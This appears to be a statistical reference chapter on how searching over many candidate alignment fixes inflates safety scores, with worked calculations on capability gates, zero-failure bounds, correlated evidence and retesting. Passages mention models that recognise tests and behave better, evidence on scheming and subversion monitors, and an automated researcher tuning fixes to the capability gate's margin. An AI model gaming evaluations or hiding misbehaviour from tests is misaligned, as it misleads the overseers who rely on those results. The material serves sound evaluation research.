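Chen and colleagues published the exact rule they used to reject fixes that damage a model's general abilities, so its margin is easy to calculate. The rule uses 300 items from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). For each benchmark, they compute 95% confidence intervals for the untrained and trained models. A fix fails only if the trained model's interval lies entirely below the untrained model's.

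Suppose the untrained model passes 75% of 200 items. Its interval extends 6.0 points to either side. The trained model's interval extends slightly further, 6.7 points to either side, because its pass rate is closer to 50%. The intervals stop overlapping only when the pass rate drops by more than 12.7 points (calculated for this reference). Chen and colleagues put this limit at roughly 11 to 13 points.

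This is a lenient way to compare two scores. A standard test of the difference between two independent pass rates would detect a drop of about nine points here. Because both models answer the same items, a paired comparison could detect a smaller drop, about six points with the per-item variance of 0.2 used earlier (calculated for this reference).

The five winners that lost 9.5 to 12 points on IFEval were those for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winner for reward hacking also passed the gate, despite losing ten points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate only rules out a collapse and doesn't show that capabilities are unchanged.

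#### How a search spends the tolerance

A loose gate matters more when a developer is searching for the highest safety score, because staying well inside the limit does not raise the score. Suppose a developer applies the same training method at four strengths and gets these results.

| Training strength | Safety gain | Loss in instruction-following | Gate at 12.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 2 | Pass |
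| Medium | 25 | 5 | Pass |
| High | 33 | 11 | Pass |
| Very high | 38 | 18 | Fail |

In this example, which involves no luck, the search picks the high setting, which gains eight points of safety over the medium setting but loses six more points of instruction-following. The developer might have refused that exchange if asked, but the gate treats a loss of 11 points the same as a loss of two.

With many candidates, the expected effect depends on how closely safety scores and side effects are related. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring candidate's expected loss exceeds the average candidate's by ρσκ(K), where ρ is the correlation between safety score and loss, σ is the standard deviation of the losses, and κ(K) is the factor from the shortfall formula. Suppose the average candidate loses five points, σ is four points, and ρ is 0.5. Before the gate rejects any candidates, the best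 of ten would then lose about 8 points on average and the best of 150 about 10 (calculated for this reference). The best of 150 would use most of the tolerance, although a typical candidate uses less than half.

Measurement error at the gate makes this worse. With the paired error assumed above, a candidate whose true loss is 15 points would have a measured loss below 12.7 points, and so pass, nearly one time in four (calculated for this reference). If harmful candidates also tend to score well on safety, the search will often select the ones that pass.

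Such a search might produce five losses just inside the limit. But half an hour of fine-tuning might lower a small model's IFEval score by about ten points whichever method the AAR chooses. If lower-ranked methods had much smaller losses than the winners, selection would be the more likely explanation.

The AARs knew about the limit, since they were briefed to stay above the capability floors. One of them added a technique to the shared literature survey and recommended it as an easy way to "buy back capability margin". The best AAR method for deception also included training examples meant to protect instruction-following, but deception is among the five failures with the largest IFEval losses.

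A developer who adopts several fixes in succession can lose much more than any single check allows. If each fixed model becomes the baseline for the next check, three fixes that each lower the score by eight points would all pass, leaving the model 24 points worse. Measuring every loss from the original model would catch this at the second fix.

A safer gate would have the developer state an acceptable loss, say five points, and adopt a fix only if the data rule out a larger one. A 200-item test is too small for this, because even a candidate with no measured loss could have a true loss as high as 5.2 points, and so would fail. With about 500 items, a harmless fix would pass 80% of the time (both figures calculated for this reference, with 95% one-sided confidence and the same paired variance). Under Chen and colleagues' rule, by contrast, a smaller test is easier to pass.

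### What "no failures seen" can prove

For severe failures, a developer may want to claim that none occurred in testing. The strength of that claim depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

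A test with zero failures in 3,000 trials supports an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If users then have a million similar conversations with the model, up to about 1,000 failures would still be consistent with the test.

The 3/n limit applies to a model chosen before the test. If a developer picks one of 150 candidates because it had no failures, a valid limit has to hold for all 150 at once. A simple way to get one is to divide the 5% by 150, which raises the limit to about 8/n. The table, calculated for this reference, compares the two limits and adds the limit for a single observed failure.

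| Trials | No failures, one candidate | One failure, one candidate | No failures, chosen from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.80% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.27% |

A claim about rare failures can have a margin smaller than one test result. Suppose a safety case requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. A candidate with no failures in 200 trials meets that requirement, but one failure would disqualify it. It also falls short if the developer picked it from 150 candidates for its clean result, because the confidence bound then has to account for the selection.

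In AISI's supply-chain simulations, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but AISI tested it on a smaller set than the newer models. If that set had only 40 independent runs, the upper limit on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be 7.2% (calculated for this reference), which is higher than the 6.3% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, the absence of completed attacks would not be enough to show that GPT-5.5 was safer.

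The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass any number of trials, and the bound would keep falling while the failure rate in deployment stayed the same. This is presumably why OpenAI, in its guidelines, wants developers to track test recognition and block runs when there is too much of it.

### Why more evidence doesn't remove a shared bias

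Safety cases usually combine many results, which largely cancels random errors but doesn't remove a shared tendency to overstate. If m results each overstate the truth by b points and also have independent random errors with standard deviation e, the random error in their average has standard deviation e/√m, but the average is still b points too high in expectation.

Suppose a developer has found a fix for each of ten failures, and each winning score overstates the fix's true gain by five points on average, with a remaining random error of three points. The usual 95% interval around a single score extends 5.9 points to either side and still contains the true gain about 61% of the time. The interval around the average of all ten looks more precise, extending only 1.9 points to either side, but it is more misleading because it almost never contains the true average (calculated for this reference).

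Overstatements of how well safeguards work can also multiply. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. Four independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss one in 10,000. If the developer chose each safeguard for its score and the true miss rate of each is 15%, they would together miss about five in 10,000 (calculated for this reference). That is still much better than relying on one layer, but the five-percentage-point error in each layer makes the remaining risk about five times as high as the safety case claims.

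#### Correlated errors in an overall assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* extends the problem from scores to whole bodies of research. Suppose AI agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. A developer who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is very low. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong, even though each experiment was done correctly.

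A simple calculation for this reference shows how much a shared theory can weaken the evidence from many papers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and each reassuring paper is twice as likely to appear if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers reduce the chance of scheming to 0.02%. Now suppose the papers share a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case they would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten papers then reduce the chance only to 2.5%, about 100 times as high. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would barely lower it further.

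The AISI researchers identify three sources of such correlation. Agents share weights, training data and the biases of the reward models used to train them. Human reviewers share blind spots, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Chen and colleagues' set-up has some of this overlap, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and separate copies of it checked the code and looked for cheating. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the answers. The results may still be right, but these checks provide less protection than the same number of unrelated ones would.

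Training on human approval adds its own selection effect, because reviewers reject the mistakes they notice and those that remain tend to be the hardest for them to find. Using an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. The AISI researchers suggest that Bayesian belief networks, which map how uncertain claims depend on one another, might help, but they don't claim to have a complete solution.

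#### How much slack judgement provides

A release can be safe even if one of its evaluation scores is inflated, because deployment decisions also draw on monitoring, internal use and expert judgement. These can provide a margin of safety that no single score shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Luck or bias in a benchmark could not have hidden those failures from the employees using the model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access.

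Outside assessors can add evidence too. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which will test four claims: training didn't reward subversion, strong evaluations don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims draw on different kinds of data, so an inflated benchmark score shouldn't affect them all. But they aren't fully independent, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of observed attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

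Chen and colleagues reply more narrowly to the AISI researchers, arguing that for well-characterised failures an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works, so flawed human judgement is less of a danger. This is a reasonable answer to worries about errors in individual results, but a developer still needs a way to combine ten such results into a judgement about a whole model.

Expert judgement can also correct for selection, but only if the experts know about it. Several managers with veto power provide less margin than their number suggests if they all read the same safety case and it omits how many candidates the developer tried. If reviewers learn only that a fix closed 82% of the headroom on deception, they will probably take the figure at face value. Knowing that the fix was the best of 163 candidates would let them ask for a new test before relying on it.

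## How many candidates it takes before a spurious fix is likely to be adopted

A long search makes it almost certain that at least one worthless fix will pass the developer's test. The developer won't necessarily adopt it, because only the top scorer is adopted and a fix that really works may outscore all those that passed by luck. A less serious failure is adopting a fix that helps, but by less than the decision requires. These three probabilities change differently as the search gets longer, and a longer search can even reduce the chance of adopting a worthless fix or one that falls short.

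The figures in this section were calculated for this reference unless the text names a study. Many express a candidate's true gain in standard errors. One standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a single candidate's measured gain, which is 3.2 percentage points on a 200-item test at the noisy end of the range that Hu and Tang observed.

### The chance that some worthless candidate passes

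Suppose a candidate passes if its measured gain is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. A candidate with no effect then has a probability α = 0.025 of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of K worthless candidates passes is:

**1 − (1 − α)ᴷ**

The chance that at least one worthless candidate passes is about 5% with two such candidates, 20% with nine and 51% with 28. With 150, it is 98%, and about four pass on average.

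If half of the error variance comes from the shared comparison with the incumbent, the chance that any of 28 worthless candidates passes falls from 51% to about 25%. The average number that pass stays the same, so the false passes come in clusters. If ten candidates pass at once, the incumbent may have scored badly by chance.

The same formula applies to rare failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Among 14 such models, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will do so. Requiring 1,000 trials without a failure would raise the number of models needed for that 50% chance from 14 to about 16,000, but a model that fails 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

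A test can keep the risk of adopting a spurious fix low for each candidate and still leave a high risk over the whole search. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test for AI agents that repeatedly revise their own prompts. A stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the candidate gets an item right, and shrinks by half each time only the incumbent does. The agent adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever being adopted, however often the agent checks the stake.

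That 5% applies to one candidate, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If 14 worthless candidates each had a 5% chance, the chance of adopting at least one would be 51%. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if the developer picks the best of several candidates and then tests it on the same items used to pick it.

### The chance that a worthless candidate wins

Suppose one candidate works and the others have no effect. The developer will adopt an ineffective one only if the highest-scoring of them outscores the one that works. The expected top score among ineffective candidates reaches two standard errors with about 27 of them, three with about 440 and four with about 18,500. A working candidate whose true gain equals that expected top score has roughly an even chance of being adopted.

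The assumption that only one candidate works, however long the search, is often unrealistic. The table compares the case of one working candidate with a case in which 10% of the candidates work. All working candidates have the same true gain, and all errors are independent and normally distributed. Each cell gives the chance that the top-scoring candidate does not work.

| True gain of a working candidate | 10 candidates, 1 works | 100 candidates, 1 works | 1,000 candidates, 1 works | 100 candidates, 10 work | 1,000 candidates, 100 work |
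|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 66% | 92% | 98% | 47% | 29% |
| 2 standard errors | 33% | 68% | 88% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 standard errors | 10% | 32% | 59% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 4 standard errors | 2% | 9% | 24% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

If only one candidate works, a longer search adds only worthless ones. If 10% of candidates work, a longer search also adds working candidates, and the best of these will have been lucky too, so a worthless candidate needs enough luck to overcome both that luck and the true gain. In a search over 150 candidates with a true gain of two standard errors, the risk of adopting a worthless one is 72% if one candidate works and 5% if 15 do.

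A developer therefore needs to know whether later candidates include new fixes that work or only more variations on ones that don't. In Hu and Tang's loops, between 4% and 39% of later rewrites were improvements. There is less evidence about alignment fixes. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from experienced researchers for seven of their failures. For three of the seven, no idea scored above zero after the capability check. The scoring was strict, so some of those ideas may have helped a little, but a batch of sensible proposals may still contain no fix that works.

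ZayxShawn tested a loop that contained one known improvement. The starting prompt for a small Qwen model included a harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved the model's maths results. Another model proposed edits, and the loop accepted any edit that scored higher on the same 40 problems. A separate set of 120 problems, which the loop never used, showed whether each accepted edit had helped. The loop accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not improve results on the separate set. Between 10 and 33% made the results worse.

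These loops usually found the real improvement, because it was worth more than 50 percentage points. They also adopted worthless edits, because they kept accepting changes after finding the real one. A developer who picks one winner at the end of a search can adopt at most one spurious fix, but a loop can adopt many.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. The loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% were false improvements, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Some edits ZayxShawn counted as false improvements may have helped slightly. If the noise was at the upper end of Hu and Tang's range, an edit with a true gain of one point would show no improvement on 120 problems about four times in ten. Hu and Tang saw a decline similar to the weakest model's in their exploratory runs, but not in their larger, pre-registered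 study. There is therefore stronger evidence that such loops accept many useless changes than that they make a model much worse.

### The chance that the winner works but falls short

A winning fix can be almost certain to help but still unlikely to achieve the gain a safety case requires. In the earlier example, true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points and errors have one of 3. If the average candidate has no effect and the winner's measured gain is 13 points, its expected true gain is 64% of that, or 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The chance that the winner is worthless or harmful is below 1 in 1,000. But if the safety case requires a true gain of 10 points, the chance that the winner falls short is about 76%.

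Whether a longer search helps depends on how the developer uses the score. The table shows the same example with a required gain of ten points.

| Candidates | Average true gain of the winner | Chance that the winner falls short of ten points | Chance that it falls short but measures at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 95% | 17% |
| 150 | 8.5 points | 71% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 points | 18% | 18% |

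With ten candidates, the highest-scoring fix is rarely good enough to adopt, but its measured gain is usually below the bar too. With 10,000, the highest-scoring fix usually is good enough. The developer is most likely to be misled at around 150 candidates, where luck is often just enough to lift the measured gain over the bar while the true gain stays below it. Such a fix may still have some real benefit, so a test of whether its gain is above zero wouldn't detect the problem.

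### How high to set the bar when most proposals are harmful

If most candidates make the model worse, a positive score is weak evidence that the winner is an improvement. Hu and Tang work out how high the score should be under the assumptions of the shortfall formula, with mean μ and standard deviation s for the true gains and standard deviation e for the errors. The expected true gain of a candidate that measures m is μ + h²(m − μ), where h² is s²/(s² + e²). This is above zero when:

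**m > −μe²/s²**

If the average candidate is harmful (μ < 0), the threshold is positive. It rises as the test gets noisier and falls as the candidates differ more, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a real difference.

In a pilot for one of Hu and Tang's settings, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With a per-item variance of 0.2, the measured gain needed to adopt a candidate would be 1.9 points on a 200-item test, 5.8 on 64 items and 23 on 16 items. A developer using the 16-item test should therefore reject even a candidate that appears to improve accuracy by 20 points.

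The threshold can also be high on a larger test if the candidates' true gains are similar. Suppose the average alignment fix lowers the score by three points, true gains have a standard deviation of two points, and the developer uses the 200-item test. The threshold is then 7.5 points. The best of 150 candidates would have a measured gain of 6.9 points on average, but its average true gain would be slightly below zero.

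| Candidates | Chance of adopting a harmful fix if any positive score is enough | Chance with a 7.5-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 69% | 1% |
| 150 | 54% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 26% |

With a single candidate, the developer usually sees that it is no good and keeps the incumbent. With ten, a positive score by luck is more likely, but there are still too few candidates to make finding one of the rare good fixes likely. As the number grows past ten, the winner gradually gets better. The 7.5-point threshold helps most in searches of moderate length. At 150 candidates, the developer using it keeps the incumbent about two thirds of the time.

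Even with the threshold, a large share of adopted fixes would be harmful. The formula maximises the average true gain, so a fix with a 45% chance of doing harm passes if its expected benefit is positive. A developer who considers harm worse than a missed improvement should set a higher threshold.

The threshold assumes that the developer knows μ and s, that all candidates are scored on fresh items, and that the error in the incumbent's score is negligible. Hu and Tang also derive a version that allows for the incumbent's error. When they used such thresholds over complete runs with reused items, the final instructions were on average 2.1 points worse than in loops that accepted any measured improvement, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A conventional 5% significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement in the two settings where large gains were available.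 A strict threshold rejects some fixes that work as well as spurious ones, and in a loop each rejection removes a starting point for further improvements.

### Why the top scorer is often still the right choice

Even when a developer knows the winning score is inflated, the winning candidate is usually still the best choice. Suppose the developer has no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one candidate to be better than another, and tests them all equally carefully. Correcting for luck then pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion, so the top candidate keeps a smaller lead. If the errors are normally distributed, no other candidate has a higher expected true gain.

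*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which studies randomised experiments in business and public policy, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. Suppose the winner's measured gain is 13 points and its true gain is 8, while the best candidate's true gain is 10. The estimate is five points too high, but the regret is only two points. Correcting the estimate without changing the choice leaves the regret at two points. In the paper's simulations, choosing the option with the highest uncorrected score did well at keeping regret low whenever the options really differed. If the options are equally good, there is no regret whichever one is chosen.

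This argument is about choosing among candidates, and it doesn't show whether the winner is better than the incumbent. The incumbent differs from the other candidates because it may be the result of years of work while most proposals are harmful. Berman and colleagues call the choice between the two a "champion-challenger" decision and expect most challengers to an optimised default to have no effect. They also warn against correcting too aggressively, because some corrections make the estimate too variable for the developer to tell whether switching is worthwhile.

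A required safety level raises the same problem, because luck that leaves the ranking unchanged can still lift the winner over the bar.

The ranking can change if the developer has good reason to expect more from some candidates than from others. Suppose fixes of a familiar type gain 3 points on average and fixes of a new type lose 6, with the same spreads as in the earlier example (4 points for true gains and 3 for errors). A familiar fix that measures 8 points has an expected true gain of 6.2, while a new one that measures 10 has an expected true gain of only 4.2. The developer should therefore choose the familiar fix, despite its lower score.

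#### More search and heavy-tailed errors

A longer search can only do harm if the candidates are all equally bad, though it isn't harmful in itself when errors are normal and the candidates really differ. On the 200-item test, a candidate that lowers true performance by five points has a 6% chance of appearing to be an improvement. With 12 such candidates, there is about a one-half chance that at least one will appear to be an improvement, and with 150 it is almost certain. Hu and Tang prove that a loop in this situation gets steadily worse if it uses fresh items each time, even though every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

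Heavy-tailed errors weaken the case for adopting the top-scoring candidate and for searching longer. The chance that at least one of 150 worthless candidates scores at least four standard errors above zero is about 0.5% with normal errors, but 37% with the heavy-tailed curve used earlier (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

An extremely high score can then be less promising than a moderately high one. Suppose true gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points in 99% of training runs, but a fault in the measurement raises it to 20 in the other 1%. A candidate that measures 12 points has an expected true gain of about 7.4. One that measures 30 has an expected true gain of only about 1.2, because a score that high almost certainly comes from a faulty measurement. A developer who sees one score far above all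 the others should rerun it before trusting it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from a reward that imperfectly reflects what people want. If the reward's errors have light tails, relaxing the limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point allows arbitrarily large real improvements. If the errors have heavy tails, some models get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

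When the errors in the estimated gains are independent of the true gains, the winner is, on average, at least as good as a candidate picked at random. If a random candidate is worse than the incumbent, the winner can still be worse too. But if harmful fixes tend to have larger errors in their favour, the winner can be worse than a random candidate.

#### Do earlier failures count against a fix that passes?

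Suppose a developer tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that passes. If the candidates are independent and each gets a fresh test, the number of earlier failures doesn't change the chance that the passing candidate works. For example, suppose 10% of candidates work, a working one passes 80% of the time, and a worthless one passes 2.5% of the time. Then 8% of all candidates work and pass, and 2.25% are worthless and pass, so a candidate that passes has a 78% chance of working, whether it was the first tested or the fortieth.

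Testing candidates until one meets a fixed bar differs from choosing the highest score because whether a candidate passes doesn't depend on the others. The developer will need more attempts if good candidates are rare, but each pass is equally good evidence.

In practice, the developer doesn't know what share of candidates work, and a series of failures is evidence that the share is low. Suppose that, before any testing, the share is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it works is 65%. If a candidate passes only after 30 failures, the chance is 38%, because that many failures would be unusual if 10% of candidates worked, so the share is more likely to be 1%.

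Reusing the same items undermines the argument more directly, because the results are no longer independent. If those items happen to favour models that hedge, any fix that encourages hedging has a good chance of passing.

The AARs base new proposals on earlier scores, which can make a pass either more or less convincing. If an AAR learns what the test rewards but not how to fix the failure, worthless candidates will pass more often. In the example above, raising their pass rate from 2.5% to 20% reduces the chance that a passing candidate works from 78% to 31%. If the AAR also learns to propose better fixes, so that 30% of candidates work, the chance is 63%.

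When Chen and colleagues removed the AARs' shared forum, the best sycophancy score fell by about six points of headroom. Even if that drop wasn't just chance, it doesn't show which kind of learning had raised the score, because either kind would raise it.

### Critical search volumes

The table below gives the number of candidates at which the chance of adopting a worthless fix passes 5%, 20% and 50%. It assumes that exactly one candidate works, the others have no effect, and the errors are independent and normal. For comparison, the last column gives the risk in a search over 150 candidates when 15 of them work. Candidate counts above 100 are approximate.

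| True gain of the working fix | The same gain on a noisy 200-item test | Risk passes 5% | Risk passes 20% | Risk passes 50% | Risk if 15 of 150 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 3.2 points | 2 candidates | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| 2 standard errors | 6.3 points | 2 | 5 | 29 | 5% |
| 3 standard errors | 9.5 points | 5 | 33 | 450 | 0.1% |
| 4 standard errors | 12.6 points | 42 | 630 | 19,000 | below 0.1% |
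| 5 standard errors | 15.8 points | 1,000 | 32,000 | 2 million | below 0.1% |

A search with about 150 candidates, the size of a typical AAR run, is risky when the best available fix has an effect of three standard errors or less and few other candidates work. Late refinements are often that small. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.2 points, which would be only one standard error on this test, so four ineffective candidates would be enough to make a wrong choice more likely than not. A first fix that improves the score by tens of points has a far larger effect than any in the table.

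The critical volumes depend on several assumptions. They are higher if the other candidates are harmful rather than useless, because harmful candidates need more luck to win. They are also higher if candidates share part of their error. If half of the variance is shared, a gain of a given number of points counts as 1.4 times as many standard errors. If errors are heavy-tailed, the volumes listed in the lower rows can be much too high.

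Using 800 test items instead of 200 halves the standard error, which moves a gain of 6.3 points from the second row of the table to the fourth. It would then take about 19,000 candidates, rather than 29, for the risk of adopting a worthless fix to exceed one half.

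## How many fresh evaluations a winner needs

Testing all 150 candidates on 800 items instead of 200 would take 90,000 extra evaluations, counting one model's answer to one item as an evaluation. Most of them would go to candidates that nobody is going to adopt. It is usually cheaper to search with the small test and then test only the winner again on new items. A few hundred are often enough to deal with luck in the items, but luck in training, a judge's preferences and the transfer gap need other remedies. (Sample sizes, error figures and budgets in this section are calculations made for this reference unless the text names a study.)

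### Sizing a test for one winner

On n new items, the measured gain has a standard error of √(v/n), where v is the per-item variance of the paired difference between the candidate and the incumbent. Suppose the developer accepts a fix only if its measured gain is at least z₁₋α standard errors above zero. With α = 0.025 the bar is 1.96 standard errors, and a worthless fix passes 2.5% of the time. For a useful fix to pass with probability 1 − β, its true gain d has to be another z₁₋β standard errors above the bar, which is 0.84 for an 80% chance. So d must equal (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) · √(v/n), which gives:

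**n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · v / d²**

With these values, the squared factor is 7.85. At v = 0.1, near the middle of the range that Hu and Tang observed, the developer needs about 80 items to confirm a gain of 10 points, 310 for 5 points and 2,000 for 2 points. Across the whole range of v, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 95 to 630 items.

These numbers depend on testing both models on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the Llama 3 developers used unpaired intervals, which are much wider. If two models each pass about 60% of the items, an unpaired comparison has a per-item variance of 0.48, so it needs nearly five times as many items as a paired one with v = 0.1.

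It is safer to set d to the smallest gain that would justify switching than to the winner's measured gain, which is inflated. In the earlier example, with a 4-point spread of true gains and 3-point errors, the best of 150 fixes has a measured gain of about 13 points but a true gain of about 8.5. A test sized to detect a 13-point gain would have 46 items and would miss an 8.5-point gain more than half the time.

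If a safety case claims a gain of at least five points, d is the difference between the true gain and five. The number of items needed is proportional to 1/d², so a fix that truly gains eight points needs about 870 items to support that claim, compared with 120 to show only that it helps.

### One winner, five or all 150

Running confirmation tests on several candidates gives worthless ones more chances to pass. The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of candidates in those tests, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 2.5%. The table assumes v = 0.1, and its evaluation counts include the incumbent's answers.

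| Candidates confirmed | Factor in the formula | Items for a 5-point gain | Evaluations for a 5-point gain | Evaluations for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85 | 310 | 630 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 470 | 2,800 | 17,500 |
| 150 | 19.6 | 780 | 118,000 | 740,000 |

Correcting for 150 tests instead of one multiplies the items needed per candidate by only two and a half. Most of the extra evaluations come from running so many candidates through the larger test. Confirming a shortlist of five adds less than a tenth to the search's 30,000 evaluations, while confirming every candidate would take about four times as many evaluations as the search.

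The loss from ignoring the other 145 candidates depends on how many of them are good. In the example with a 4-point spread, the truly best candidate gains 10.6 points on average and makes the top five about 67% of the time. Missing it usually loses little, because the shortlist usually contains something nearly as good. A developer who knew the true gains of the top five exactly, and chose the best, would gain about 10 points on average.

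Missing the best candidate is much worse if it is the only one that works. Suppose only one of 150 fixes works, with a true gain of two standard errors, or 6.3 points on a noisy 200-item test. It comes first only 28% of the time. If the developer confirms just the winner, only about 7% of the fixes that pass would be worthless, but about three times in four the developer ends up without a fix. The working fix is in the top five about 55% of the time and in the top 20 about 81% of the time. A developer who expects few good candidates should therefore run fresh evaluations on a longer shortlist.

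Choosing the best candidate from the shortlist and measuring its effect call for different allocations of items. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025) studies this conflict in experiments with several treatments. It measures the squared error of the final estimate against the effect of the truly best treatment, and splits that error into the variance of the estimate and the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the squared difference between the treatments. Choosing well requires a fairly even split of test subjects between treatments, while a precise estimate requires putting more of them on the likely winner. For a shortlist, this suggests first giving all five candidates the same number of new items, then using the rest on the best one. A final test of only one candidate on another set of new items needs no correction for multiple tests.

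Choosing on half of the original items and confirming on the other half saves money but makes the choice worse, as Berman and colleagues show for randomised experiments. If one of two candidates is truly 5 points better and the standard error of their difference is 3.2 points on the full set of items, the developer picks the wrong one 6% of the time with all the items and 13% with half. When Hu and Tang split their small selection sets this way, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse on average than without a confirmation step, though this could be chance (p = 0.19).

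### Luck in the training run

A training method can score well because one run happened to go well, for example because of the order in which the model saw the data. Testing that model on new items won't reveal the luck, because the model really is better on items of this kind. The next model trained with the same method probably won't do well.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that, with one random seed, a larger training set seemed to reduce errors steadily, from 4.9% to 3.5% of the test items. One step of that decline was statistically significant on those items. When the researchers retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds, the average error was about 4% at every size, and the original best run was the best of sixteen.

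Other studies have found seed effects of a similar relative size. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), scores for how closely generated text matched a reference had a standard deviation of 0.62 to 0.97 points between seeds. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points from the choice of test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that on a 35-billion-parameter model, differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. But the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied across the same three seeds, so a developer has to measure seed noise separately for each behaviour. None of these studies tested alignment fixes, so seed effects in a half-hour AAR training run could be larger or smaller.

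If a method's seed-to-seed standard deviation is τ and the developer tests r new runs on n new items, the variance of the average gain is approximately:

**τ²/r + v/n**

Testing on more items shrinks only the second term, the error from the choice of items. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) tested language models on 600,000 reviews, which made this error negligible. The remaining variation came from training.

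The table shows the smallest gain that a developer has an 80% chance of confirming if τ is 2 points and v is 0.1.

| New training runs | 200 items | 800 items | 3,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

With one run, even an unlimited number of items would not let the developer reliably confirm a gain below 5.6 points.

With these values, the variance on a 200-item test is 5 from the items and 4 from the seed. The total of 9 gives the 3-point standard deviation in the earlier example. The winner measures about 13.2 points in the search, 10.6 on new items with the same weights, and 8.5 after retraining. Testing on new items alone would therefore leave nearly half of the total drop undetected.

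Retraining is necessary when the developer will use the method again, for instance on a larger model or the next release. It isn't necessary when the developer deploys the exact weights that won, because any benefit from a lucky training run stays in those weights, or when the fix is a prompt, which involves no training. When retraining is necessary, a rough rule is to add training runs if τ²/r is larger than v/n. The average should exclude the original run, because luck in that run helped the method win.

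Three runs are enough for a fair average but not for a good estimate of τ. If results are normally distributed, the true value could be from half to six times the estimate. Retraining ten mid-ranked methods once each and pooling the differences would narrow that range to 0.7 to 1.8 times. This is practical for an AAR method, since Chen and colleagues' runs each take about 30 minutes on one GPU.

### Noise in an AI judge

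An AI judge may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had a judge grade 200 answers per task ten times each. The resulting uncertainty was about as large as the typical difference between adjacent models in the ranking.

Collecting new answers usually reduces this noise more than having the judge regrade the same ones. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), each model answered the questions three times, and each set of answers was graded three times. The scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between gradings of the same answers. New test items are better still when the developer has them, because each one adds a new answer and a new grade, and also reduces the noise from the choice of items.

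A judge's consistent preference for one model over another is harder to remove. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separated these sources in 350,000 judgements and gives the error variance of a model's score as:

**σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)**

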